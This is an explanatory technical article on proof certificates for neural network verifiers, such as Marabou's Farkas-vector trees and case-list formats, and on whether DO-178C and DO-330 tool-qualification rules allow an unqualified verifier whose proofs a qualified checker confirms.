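# Checking a neural network verifier's proofs instead of qualifying the verifier: what certification precedent supports

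## What is a neural network verifier, and why check its answers?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a trained network for every input in a given region, whereas testing covers only some of those inputs. Its main intended uses are safety-critical, such as software that warns pilots of a collision, where the developer has to convince an outside authority. Aviation and similar industries normally require evidence that a software tool is reliable before they accept its answers, a process known as tool qualification. An alternative is to leave the verifier unqualified, have it write out a proof of each answer, and check the proof with a small independent program. How far certification practice supports this alternative depends on the rules for tools and on a few precedents, including model checkers, compilers and railway signalling.

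### Networks, properties and verdicts

Most of the networks in this field are feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction and come out as scores. Each unit (neuron) in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using weights fixed in training, then adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) = \max(0, b)$, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer normally omits the non-linear function.

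*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the task with a toy network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the second multiplies that result by −2 and applies ReLU, and the output equals the second neuron's value. The task is to determine whether the output can fall between 0.25 and 0.5 when $x_1$ is between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ is between −1 and 1. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 1, so the second neuron receives at most −2 and returns 0. The output is therefore 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region, and never falls between 0.25 and 0.5.

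This method becomes impractical for larger networks because many neurons can receive either a positive or a negative sum, depending on the input. The verifier has to consider two cases for each such neuron, so $n$ of them give up to $2^n$ combinations. The problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple linear conditions, so no known method is fast on every case. Practical tools compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output, and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

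A property consists of an input region and a condition that the outputs must meet everywhere in that region. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid an intruder. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives Property 3 in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". The verifier needs the first part of that sentence written as an interval for each of the five measurements. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so the output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not score lowest.

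The other common kind of property is image robustness. Take a photograph $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly as class $y$, and allow every pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$. The property is that the correct class still wins:

$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every wrong class } i \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

A typical setting uses small colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, and an $\epsilon$ of 2/255, which is two steps on a 255-step brightness scale. If we count only whole steps, each image has up to $5^{3072}$ variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

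A verifier returns one of three verdicts: the property holds, it is violated, or the tool reached no answer, often because time ran out. Many tools print "unsat" for "holds" and "sat" for "violated", since the user gives them the negated property and asks whether any input satisfies it. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. A sound verifier may still often fail to reach an answer, which leaves the developer without a result, but an unsound "holds" can lead the developer to put a faulty network into service.

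### A verdict with evidence and a verdict without

A "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample, a specific input for which the output condition fails. Anyone who has the network can run it on that input and confirm the failure without knowing how the verifier works. A "holds" verdict covers an infinite set of inputs and normally comes with no evidence to check, so a reader who doubts it can only repeat the verification. Isac and colleagues built their work on this asymmetry.

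In the field's annual contest, a tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", gets nothing for no answer, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, a reported violation counts only if replaying the tool's counterexample confirms it. A "holds" verdict therefore stands unless some competitor finds a valid counterexample.

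SobolBox, one of the entrants, for example, samples the input region to search for the extremes of the output. Its author describes its "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", because sampling can miss the worst case. The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 of these verdicts and gave it full marks on two benchmarks. Its answers on those benchmarks may all have been right, but the scoring could not distinguish a well-informed guess from a proof.

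Replaying a counterexample has its own, much smaller difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some inputs violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another because the two machines rounded differently. The organisers scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Moving from strict scoring to the tolerance raised the number of penalised results from 62 to 495 and cut the number of credited "holds" verdicts by the same 433. SobolBox accounted for 382 of these and four other tools for the remaining 51. Not all of them were mistakes, since a property that is true as written can become false once the organisers relax it. The 2026 rules therefore stopped near-miss counterexamples from counting against a rival's "holds".

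### Verifiers do give wrong "holds" verdicts

The 2026 results list penalties for eight of the thirteen tools, but that count includes both false "holds" verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples. By far the largest entry, 955 for a new tool called Agate, is due in large part to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. On 200 robustness cases for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a tool called ACT reported "holds" for all 200, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did so for 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of these cases. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but on another image benchmark it proved 35 of 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The published results don't show whether ACT's 77 extra transformer verdicts are correct.

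In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported "holds" on every transformer case in the same benchmark, and the organisers later found the result unsound. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this episode as a reason for building test cases with known answers. It includes 206 cases with a hidden counterexample, built from 26 small networks trained to misbehave at chosen points while resisting the usual search methods. Any "holds" verdict on one of these cases is wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, each had a configuration that "proved" all nine planted cases on one network. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of 30 cases across three networks. The samples are small, the tools made no such error on most of the networks, and the versions date from 2023 and 2024, but the results show that a tool with a sound design can still produce false proofs.

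α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared this failure because both used a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly treated two settings of an averaging layer as always equal and gave no warning when they differed. Safety engineers call this a common-cause error. It matters for certification because running both verifiers and getting the same answer would not have exposed the mistake. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

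Bugs like this are still being found. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports one in how an open-source verifier handled properties whose negation contains an "or". For these properties, a verifier must rule out every alternative before it can answer "holds". Image robustness is one example, because the photograph could be assigned to any of the wrong classes. The bug appeared only under a particular combination of conditions, and the developers accepted a fix. The paper warns that benchmarks can hide such failures if they take their answers from agreement among verifiers.

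The earlier evidence came from rounding errors. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so in a common format $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes attacks published in 2020 and 2021 that exploited such errors. Jia and Rinard used a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network, while Zombori and colleagues used numerical errors inside the optimisation solver that a verifier called. Today's leading tools mostly work by propagating bounds, and sound verifiers of this kind do not have that solver weakness. The auto_LiRPA bug, however, was in bound-propagation code.

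### Why qualification is hard, and the three options

A certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, decides whether a product is safe enough to enter service. Its staff examine the developer's evidence against a set of objectives rather than repeating the developer's work. When they accept an activity as meeting an objective, the developer earns certification credit for it. If the developer uses a program to replace or shorten some of that activity, and the program might be wrong, the developer must show that the program can be relied on for a specific use in a specific project. This process is called tool qualification.

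Three documents from the standards body RTCA set the terms in civil aviation:

- DO-178C lists the objectives that airborne software must meet.
- DO-330 explains how to qualify a software tool.
- DO-333 adapts DO-178C for developers who use formal methods, meaning mathematical models and proofs, as evidence.

The first option is to qualify the verifier itself, which would be difficult for a leading verifier such as α,β-CROWN. It runs on the machine-learning library PyTorch and on graphics processors, and for some benchmarks it calls Gurobi, a commercial solver whose internals the verifier's developers do not control. Research groups revise their tools for each year's contest, and evidence about one version does not automatically carry over to the next. Testing is also harder than for most tools, because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult case unless someone built the case to have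 a known answer.

People are also starting to write verifiers with AI coding tools. Vibecheck, which was built over two months with Claude Code, came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. It received no penalties on the regular benchmarks. If an authority wants a record of how people specified, designed and reviewed a tool, that record will be hard to produce for a program built this way, even if its answers are good.

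The second option is to prove the verifier itself correct once, so that the proof covers every later "holds" answer. Researchers have begun to do this for parts of verifiers. For example, *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk. But Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, describes a whole mature verifier as a complex multi-platform library and considers verifying it directly close to infeasible. The proof would also need to be repaired whenever the code changed.

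The third option leaves the verifier as it is and checks each of its proofs. With each "holds" verdict, the verifier also writes a proof certificate, a file of evidence that another program can check. ("Certificate" here does not mean an authority's approval.) A proof checker reads the file and accepts it only if every step follows from stated rules. If a bug leads the verifier to a false conclusion, a correct checker will reject the certificate, and the developer will have no answer rather than a false one. The verifier can then change every week, and it no longer matters who or what wrote it. Only a smaller set of things, the trusted base, still has to be trusted, and it includes the checker and the statement of the property.

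Komendantskaya points out that developers of general-purpose logic solvers met the same problem and solved it this way. The approach works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. Producing proofs can take little extra work. When Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou and ran it on ACAS Xu properties, the extra work averaged 5.7%, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original problem. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons each, far fewer than the image networks on which the leading tools now compete. The competition's organisers name compulsory proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal, but the 2026 rules did not require them.

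## What does a proof certificate for a neural network contain?

A certificate for a "holds" verdict must rule out every input that could violate the property. The most studied format contains a tree of cases and, for each final case, a vector of multipliers. A checker uses the multipliers to add up the network's equations and reach a contradiction. A small network that illustrates all these parts has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, one hidden unit $h = \max(0, 2x-1)$ and an output $y = h - x$. The property is that $y$ stays below 0.25 for every allowed input.

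### Equations, bounds and cases

The verifier looks for an input that satisfies the negated property, $y \ge 0.25$. To search, it separates the linear part of the network from the ReLU part, here in the encoding used by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Let $b$ be the sum that enters the hidden unit, so $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, and let $a$ be the difference $h - b$. This difference is never negative, because ReLU never returns less than its input. A dummy variable $k$, always equal to 1, carries the constant term so that every equation has zero on the right:

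$$\begin{aligned}
\text{E1:}\quad & 2x - k - b = 0\\
\text{E2:}\quad & h - x - y = 0\\
\text{E3:}\quad & h - b - a = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Each variable also has a lower and an upper bound:

- $0 \le x \le 1$, from the input region, and $k = 1$.
- $-1 \le b \le 1$ and $0 \le h \le 1$, from pushing the range of $x$ through the network.
- $0 \le a \le 2$, where 2 is the largest $h$ minus the smallest $b$.
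- $0.25 \le y \le 1$, where 0.25 comes from the negated property and 1 is the largest $h$ minus the smallest $x$.

The bound $y \le 1$ is loose, because $h$ is largest at one end of the input range and $x$ is smallest at the other. Neither this bound nor the equations rule out a violation, since the values $x=0$, $b=-1$, $h=1$, $a=2$, $y=1$ satisfy E1 to E3 and all the bounds. No real run of the network produces these values, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)$ is 0, but the linear constraints cannot exclude them.

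The verifier therefore splits the problem on the ReLU. In the inactive case, the unit's input is negative or zero and its output is zero, so $b \le 0$ and $h \le 0$. In the active case, the unit returns its input unchanged, so $b \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$. Each case has only linear constraints. A larger network may need further splits inside each case, which gives a tree with a split at every inner node and a closed case at every leaf.

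### The Farkas lemma

To close a leaf, the verifier must show that its linear constraints have no solution. The Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear systems, says that a short proof always exists. Write the equations as $A V = 0$, where $V$ lists the variables $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and each $v_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The constraints have no solution if and only if there is a vector $w$, with one multiplier per equation, such that the combined expression $w^{\top} A V = \sum_i c_i v_i$ satisfies

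$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i < 0.$$

The left side of this inequality is the largest value that the combined expression can take within the bounds. Any solution would make every equation zero, so it would also make any combination of them zero. If the largest possible value is below zero, no solution exists.

The checker needs only this direction of the lemma, and applying it takes a few multiplications and additions. The verifier relies on the other direction, which guarantees that a suitable $w$ exists for every leaf that really is closed. A linear-programming solver, which finds values that satisfy linear constraints, can construct $w$ during its normal work.

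### Checking the example

The full certificate for the small network is this tree:

```
root: equations E1, E2, E3 and the starting bounds
 |-- unit inactive: b <= 0, h <= 0    w = (0, 1, 0)
 |-- unit active:   b >= 0, a <= 0    w = (1, 1, -1)
```

The checker starts at the root and confirms that the equations and bounds match the network and the negated property. It then confirms that the two branches are the two phases of the same ReLU, which together cover every value of $b$.

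At the inactive leaf, the multipliers select only E2, which gives $h - x - y = 0$. The left side is at most $0 - 0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, so it cannot be zero, and this closes the leaf.

At the active leaf, the checker computes E1 + E2 − E3:

$$(2x - k - b) + (h - x - y) - (h - b - a) = x - k - y + a = 0.$$

The left side is at most $1 - 1 - 0.25 + 0 = -0.25$, so this leaf is closed too. A hand calculation agrees. With the unit inactive, $y = -x$, and with it active, $y = x - 1$. Neither exceeds 0, and a violation requires $y$ to reach 0.25.

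Suppose a bug had attached $(0, 1, 0)$ to the active leaf as well. On that leaf, $h$ can be as large as 1, so the sum could reach $1 - 0 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The checker would reject the certificate even though the property is true, since a rejection shows only that this proof failed.

Small errors in the multipliers are often harmless. If rounding turned the active leaf's vector into $(1.001, 1, -1)$, the terms in $b$ would no longer cancel exactly, but the sum's largest value would still be −0.249. The checker recomputes the sum from the multipliers it receives, so an inexact vector is still a valid proof if that value stays below zero.

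### Lemmas for tighter bounds

Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. In the example, E2 gives $h = x + y$, so $h \ge 0 + 0.25$. A unit with a positive output must be active, so $a \le 0$ at the root. With that bound, the vector $(1, 1, -1)$ proves the contradiction without a split.

The step from $h \ge 0.25$ to $a \le 0$ depends on the shape of ReLU and does not follow from the linear equations. The certificate therefore records it as a lemma with three parts: multipliers that prove the first bound, the new bound, and the rule that connects them. Isac and colleagues (2022) give another such rule. If a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, so an earlier upper bound of 7 on the input can be tightened to 5.

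The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules and rejects any lemma that fits none of them. A mistake in a rule would affect every certificate that uses it, so the list belongs to the trusted base.

### The first implementation, in Marabou

This design comes from the 2022 work, whose authors knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced proofs for "holds" verdicts. They added it to Marabou, which solves linear constraints with the simplex algorithm. Simplex repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it derives is a combination of the original ones, and Marabou only has to record the multiples.

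Bound tightening was harder to record. One run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each step would use up the memory. Marabou keeps two vectors per variable, one justifying its current lower bound and one its current upper bound. When a new bound depends on earlier tightened bounds, Marabou substitutes their vectors, so the new bound's vector refers directly to the bounds the case started with. These vectors take storage at most proportional to the number of variables times the number of equations. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, subtracting one of its two vectors from the other gives the multipliers for the leaf.

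Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 problems, made up of four properties for each of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of them, and the certificates for these contained more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. A certificate fails if even one leaf is rejected, so 16 of the 113 failed. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one problem had many, perhaps because its equations contained very small coefficients.

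When a leaf fails, the checker passes its constraints to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that avoids rounding errors. cvc5 confirmed that all 77 of these leaves had no solution, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, and only its proofs were flawed. However, a developer who wants to avoid qualifying a complex tool would have to trust the second solver, unless it also writes a proof for the leaf that could replace the faulty one.

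The 5.7% average overhead in these tests covers only the record-keeping. The researchers had adapted only some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods and switched the others off. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) identify the slowdown from losing such optimisations as a separate overhead in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Marabou also simplified each problem before recording the proof. An error in that simplification could result in a valid proof of the wrong problem, unless someone compares the root of the tree with the original network and property.

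### How large certificates are and how to shrink them

By 2025 the size of certificates had become the main practical obstacle. Marabou stored every lemma it derived, including those that no leaf depended on. The proof-minimization method of Isac and colleagues works backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas that leaf depends on. A leaf's combined expression uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. The leaf does not depend on a lemma that supplies only the opposite bound.

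A second step uses the margin by which the sum falls below zero to decide which lemmas Marabou can delete. In the single-node version of the worked example, the sum is −0.25, and the lemma lowered the bound on $a$ from 2 to 0. Without the lemma the sum would be 1.75, so it has to stay. If the lemma had lowered the sum by only 0.1, the sum without it would be −0.15, which is still negative, and Marabou could delete it.

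The table gives average results for the variant that uses the whole tree to choose which lemmas to remove. Size is the number of multiplier vectors, counting leaves and lemmas, and times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Verification before | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 | 53,145 | 266 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
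| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 87 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| CORA (image classification) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,278 | 1,633 | 365 |
| MaxLeaky (wine classification) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 61 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Each vector has one entry per equation. An ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has roughly 600 equations in this encoding, so its average certificate before pruning had room for about 180 million numbers, though many would be zero. The original method ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. The backward analysis, without the margin step, eliminated those failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107. Another 29 problems reached the five-hour time limit.

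In the CORA results, checking a proof took longer than finding it before pruning and less time afterwards, which weakens the usual assumption that checking is quick. These networks have seven layers of 250 neurons. In the variant shown, pruning added 7% to 20% to the verification time on five benchmarks and slightly reduced it on the sixth.

Pruning probably cannot keep every certificate small. Isac and colleagues noted in 2022 that short proofs for all true properties would imply NP = coNP, an unproven claim in complexity theory that is most likely false. A developer can still get a manageable certificate for a particular network, but has no guarantee of one in advance.

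### Reusing proofs to speed up the search

A verifier can also use certificates to reduce its own search. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a tool called *Picid* that combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program for problems made of yes/no choices. The SAT solver chooses which neurons to treat as active or inactive, and Marabou tests whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they have none, Picid analyses the proof to find which choices were needed for the contradiction, then excludes every other case that contains them. Picid was much faster than two existing tools that produce comparable proofs.

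Picid writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so several existing checkers can read them. Marabou tests each vector before writing it. If the vector fails, Picid marks the step as a "hole", meaning it has no proof. A certificate with holes is incomplete evidence, and a developer would have to prove the missing steps with another solver before relying on it.

In tests on networks of up to 1,024 neurons, more than 99.9% of Picid's proofs passed the checker. Picid gave an unsound result on one problem, and its proof showed which steps could have caused the error. But Picid writes no proof for problems it settles during the initial simplification.

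Image robustness leaves a further gap because its negated property contains an "or", which Picid does not yet handle directly. The researchers therefore split each of these problems into nine, one for each wrong class. Nine valid certificates prove the original property only if the nine problems cover it completely, so anyone relying on them also has to check the program that did the splitting.

### Proving a smaller network instead

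Elboher and colleagues propose to shorten proofs by shrinking the network first. Their certificate contains a proof that the property holds for a smaller, abstract network and a proof that this network over-approximates the original, meaning that its possible outputs include every output of the original. The property therefore holds for the original network too.

The method builds the smaller network by merging neurons with similar ranges. Suppose two neurons both return values between 0.4 and 0.5 and feed the next layer with weights 1 and 2. Together they contribute between 1.2 and 1.5. The method removes both neurons and adds the interval from 1.2 to 1.5 to the next layer's constant term. To check this step, a program only has to confirm the ranges and the arithmetic.

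The interval also allows combinations that never occur in the original network. If it is too wide, the abstract network may violate the property when the original does not, and the verifier must restore some detail and try again. The procedure looks for a proof only after an ordinary verifier has found that the property holds for the abstract network, so it wastes little effort on failed attempts. The 2025 paper gives the theory but leaves the evaluation for later work, so the savings are still a prediction.

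### Certificates from other kinds of verifier

Most leading verifiers alternate between computing bounds and splitting into cases, a method called branch and bound. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses this shared structure to define a certificate that does not depend on any one tool. The certificate lists the leaves of the case tree but not how the verifier proved the property in each one. For the worked example, the list would have two entries, $b < 0$ and $b \ge 0$, with no multipliers.

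Such a certificate is compact and easy to produce, but the checker has to do more computation. For each leaf, it builds an optimisation problem from the network, the negated property and the listed choices, then uses Gurobi to determine whether a solution exists. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports tests on 400 problems and 16 networks, some with several thousand neurons and millions of parameters. The researchers extended two existing verifiers to produce the certificates, and their checker clearly outperformed earlier ones.

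The checker has only about 800 lines of code, but its correctness argument assumes that the solver it calls is correct, so Gurobi would be in the trusted base. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use Gurobi for some of their work, so a single Gurobi fault could cause errors in both the verifier and the checker (a common-cause error). The researchers suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. A Farkas vector avoids the problem because the checker can do the arithmetic itself.

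Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN get most of their speed from bound propagation, which encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that α,β-CROWN computes a linear lower bound for the output over a box of inputs and accepts the box if the minimum of that bound is high enough. Otherwise it splits the box, and it can process tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor.

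This method would prove the worked example without any split. Over the range $-1 \le b \le 1$, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line through its endpoints, so $h \le (b+1)/2$. Since $b = 2x - 1$, the right side equals $x$, so $y = h - x \le 0$. The proof is shorter than the tree, but the checker needs one more rule to confirm that the line lies above the curve.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out what the checker must then test. Given inequalities $Az \le d$, the certificate supplies multipliers $\lambda$ to prove that a linear expression $g^{\top}z$ is at most $\beta$. The checker accepts if

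$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\top}A = g^{\top}, \qquad \lambda^{\top}d \le \beta.$$

In the example, the two inequalities are $h - \tfrac{1}{2}b \le \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $b - 2x \le -1$. With multipliers 1 and ½, they add up to $h - x \le 0$, as required. The coefficients must match exactly here, so a rounding error that could be harmless in a Marabou vector would make the certificate fail. The proposal also has a merge rule, which turns bounds proved in the cases of a split into a lemma for the whole node.

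*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) follows a similar plan. Each propagation step produces a small certificate in exact fractions, and the certificates combine as the verifier refines its answer. *TorchLean* (2026) applies the idea in Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. It treats outside solvers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export. Rebuilding all of α,β-CROWN's optimisation and search inside Lean is still in progress.

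### Which networks and verifiers have certificates

The case-splitting method works for any function made of a finite number of straight pieces, with one branch for each piece. Marabou's proofs already cover functions other than ReLU. The MaxLeaky network in the table also contains max-pooling units, which return the largest of several inputs, and leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Before pruning, the proof-producing Marabou solved 175 of 177 problems on this network. Picid currently accepts only ReLU, and the checker from Duong and colleagues accepts ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers.

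Smooth functions such as the sigmoid cannot be split into straight pieces, so a certificate for them would have to justify straight-line bounds on a curve. The 2022 work left these functions to future research. It therefore excludes some networks that leading tools already handle, since the 2026 verification competition included networks with sigmoid, softmax and trigonometric functions.

Scale is a larger restriction. The proof-minimization study used every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou "reasonably scales". There were four, including only part of CORA. The competition's main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters.

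Marabou did not enter that year. The three highest-placed tools were α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, none of the 13 entrants' teams mentions certificates for "holds" verdicts when describing its tool. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, comes closest, because two of its developers helped to design the case-list format. A developer can therefore get a certificate today for a small ReLU network from Marabou or Picid, or use a research extension of another verifier, but cannot expect one from the standard version of a leading tool.

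Two of the entrants, NNV and n2v, also offer a statistical mode that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The certificates described here prove that no violation exists, so they cannot support a probabilistic result. Komendantskaya expects the newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees to face the same lack of checkable evidence.

Vehicle, a tool that uses verifiers' verdicts, does not yet check certificates either. It is a language for stating properties of networks, and it passes the verifier's results to theorem provers, which check mathematical proofs about a whole system. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), these proofs still depend on both Vehicle and the verifier being correct, although Vehicle's developers believe they could easily add certificate checking.

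## Do the rules require qualifying a tool whose output is checked?

In civil aviation, a developer does not have to qualify a tool if something else verifies the tool's output. A neural network verifier could therefore stay unqualified if a proof checker accepted a certificate for each of its "holds" verdicts. But nothing would verify the checker's answer, so the developer would have to qualify the checker, normally at the level the verifier would have needed.

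### The test in DO-178C section 12.2

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, as Cofer (2015) explains in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, a developer must qualify a tool if three conditions hold: the developer uses it to satisfy a certification objective; it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that certification requires; and no one verifies its output. Qualification has to show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

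Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* quotes DO-178C, which describes verification as typically a combination of reviews, analyses and tests. An engineer who worked through a two-leaf certificate by hand would be verifying the verifier's output, and no tool would need qualification. Nobody can do this for a certificate with a million leaves, so the developer has to use a program to check it, and section 12.2 then applies to that program as well.

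DO-178C is an industry document that matters in certification because authorities accept it. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), issued by the European aviation authority EASA, recognises DO-178C section 12.2 and DO-330 as an acceptable method for tool qualification. EASA aligned its technical content with the equivalent American circular as far as practicable. A developer may propose a different method, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the particular product.

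### Three criteria and five levels

Section 12.2 sorts tools by the harm that a fault in the tool could do:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. The usual example is a program that generates source code from a design model.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
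- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the developer claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

The criterion and the software level together set the tool qualification level (TQL). The software level, from A to D, reflects the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
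|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, and a TQL-5 tool only 14. Lawford reproduces a count in which TQL-4 adds 24 objectives to those 14, which makes 38.

DO-178B had a single class for all verification tools. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains why it was split into criteria 2 and 3. Software verification relies on several activities in a row, so that one can catch what another missed. If a developer drops an activity because of a tool's result, the tool has to be reliable enough to make up for the loss. Lawford gives the example of a team that formally proves that its code meets the low-level requirements and then skips the unit tests.

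A neural network verifier cannot change the network, so criterion 1 does not apply. If the developer claims credit only for the property the verifier proved, the verifier falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at every software level. If the developer also uses the proof to reduce testing, criterion 2 applies, and the verifier needs TQL-4 at levels A and B.

### What counts as checking the output

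According to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), the most direct published answer, a developer can skip qualifying a criterion 1 tool by verifying the tool's output independently of the tool. Projects usually leave their compilers unqualified on this basis, because they test the software the compilers produce. The paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, the two bodies that publish these standards. The Forum wrote it after the drone industry complained that qualification limits its choice of tools.

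For criteria 2 and 3, the independent verification must also include "confirmation of the activity the tool is eliminating, reducing, or automating". The Forum does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that the two kinds of tool have different outputs. A code generator outputs the product itself, which a reviewer can examine for faults, but a verification tool may output only a single line reporting that it found none. A reviewer cannot tell from that line whether the tool checked properly.

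For a "holds" verdict, the activity is showing that the network meets the property for every input in the region. A program that tested a thousand random inputs and found no violation would check the verdict without confirming this activity. A full certificate check confirms it if the checker tests every step, including whether the equations at the root match the network and property. A Picid certificate with holes would not meet the condition.

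The condition is harder to meet under criterion 2. Suppose a developer uses a proof to justify dropping some tests of the compiled network on its target hardware. Those tests could have revealed a compiler fault or a rounding difference, and a proof about the mathematical network gives no evidence about either. On a strict reading, the checker would confirm the proof but would not cover the dropped tests, so it would not excuse the verifier from qualification. The Forum does not discuss such a case. A developer would be safer claiming credit only for the property itself, or showing by other means what the dropped tests would have shown.

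Like the Forum's other papers, FTP1055 is also for information only and is not the official policy of RTCA, EUROCAE or any regulator. The condition comes from a careful reading of section 12.2 by people who work with the standards, but a certification authority could read that section differently.

### Using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one

DO-330's appendix of frequently asked questions includes FAQ D.7, on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, lists the four matters it raises: coverage of the objectives, operating conditions, common-cause errors and protection between the tools. Pothon, whose company trains developers in these standards, adds that none of the FAQs counts as new guidance.

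The qualified tool can replace only the checks it performs, so the developer has to go through every objective that applies to the unqualified tool's output. For generated source code, these include compliance with the requirements and the architecture, conformity to coding standards, and accuracy. Accuracy includes worst-case running time and memory use, which are very hard to establish from the source code alone. A certificate for a neural network can support only the claim that one property holds, so the developer must cover the remaining objectives in other ways.

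**Operating conditions.** The developer has to control how the qualified tool is configured. For a proof checker, this would include any numerical tolerance, since a loose setting could let the checker accept a sum that is slightly above zero.

To avoid common-cause errors, FAQ D.7 suggests separate development teams and processes, or a different technical approach. It compares the second option to solving an equation by one method and checking the answer by another. Proof checking fits this description well, because the verifier searches for multipliers and the checker only does the arithmetic.

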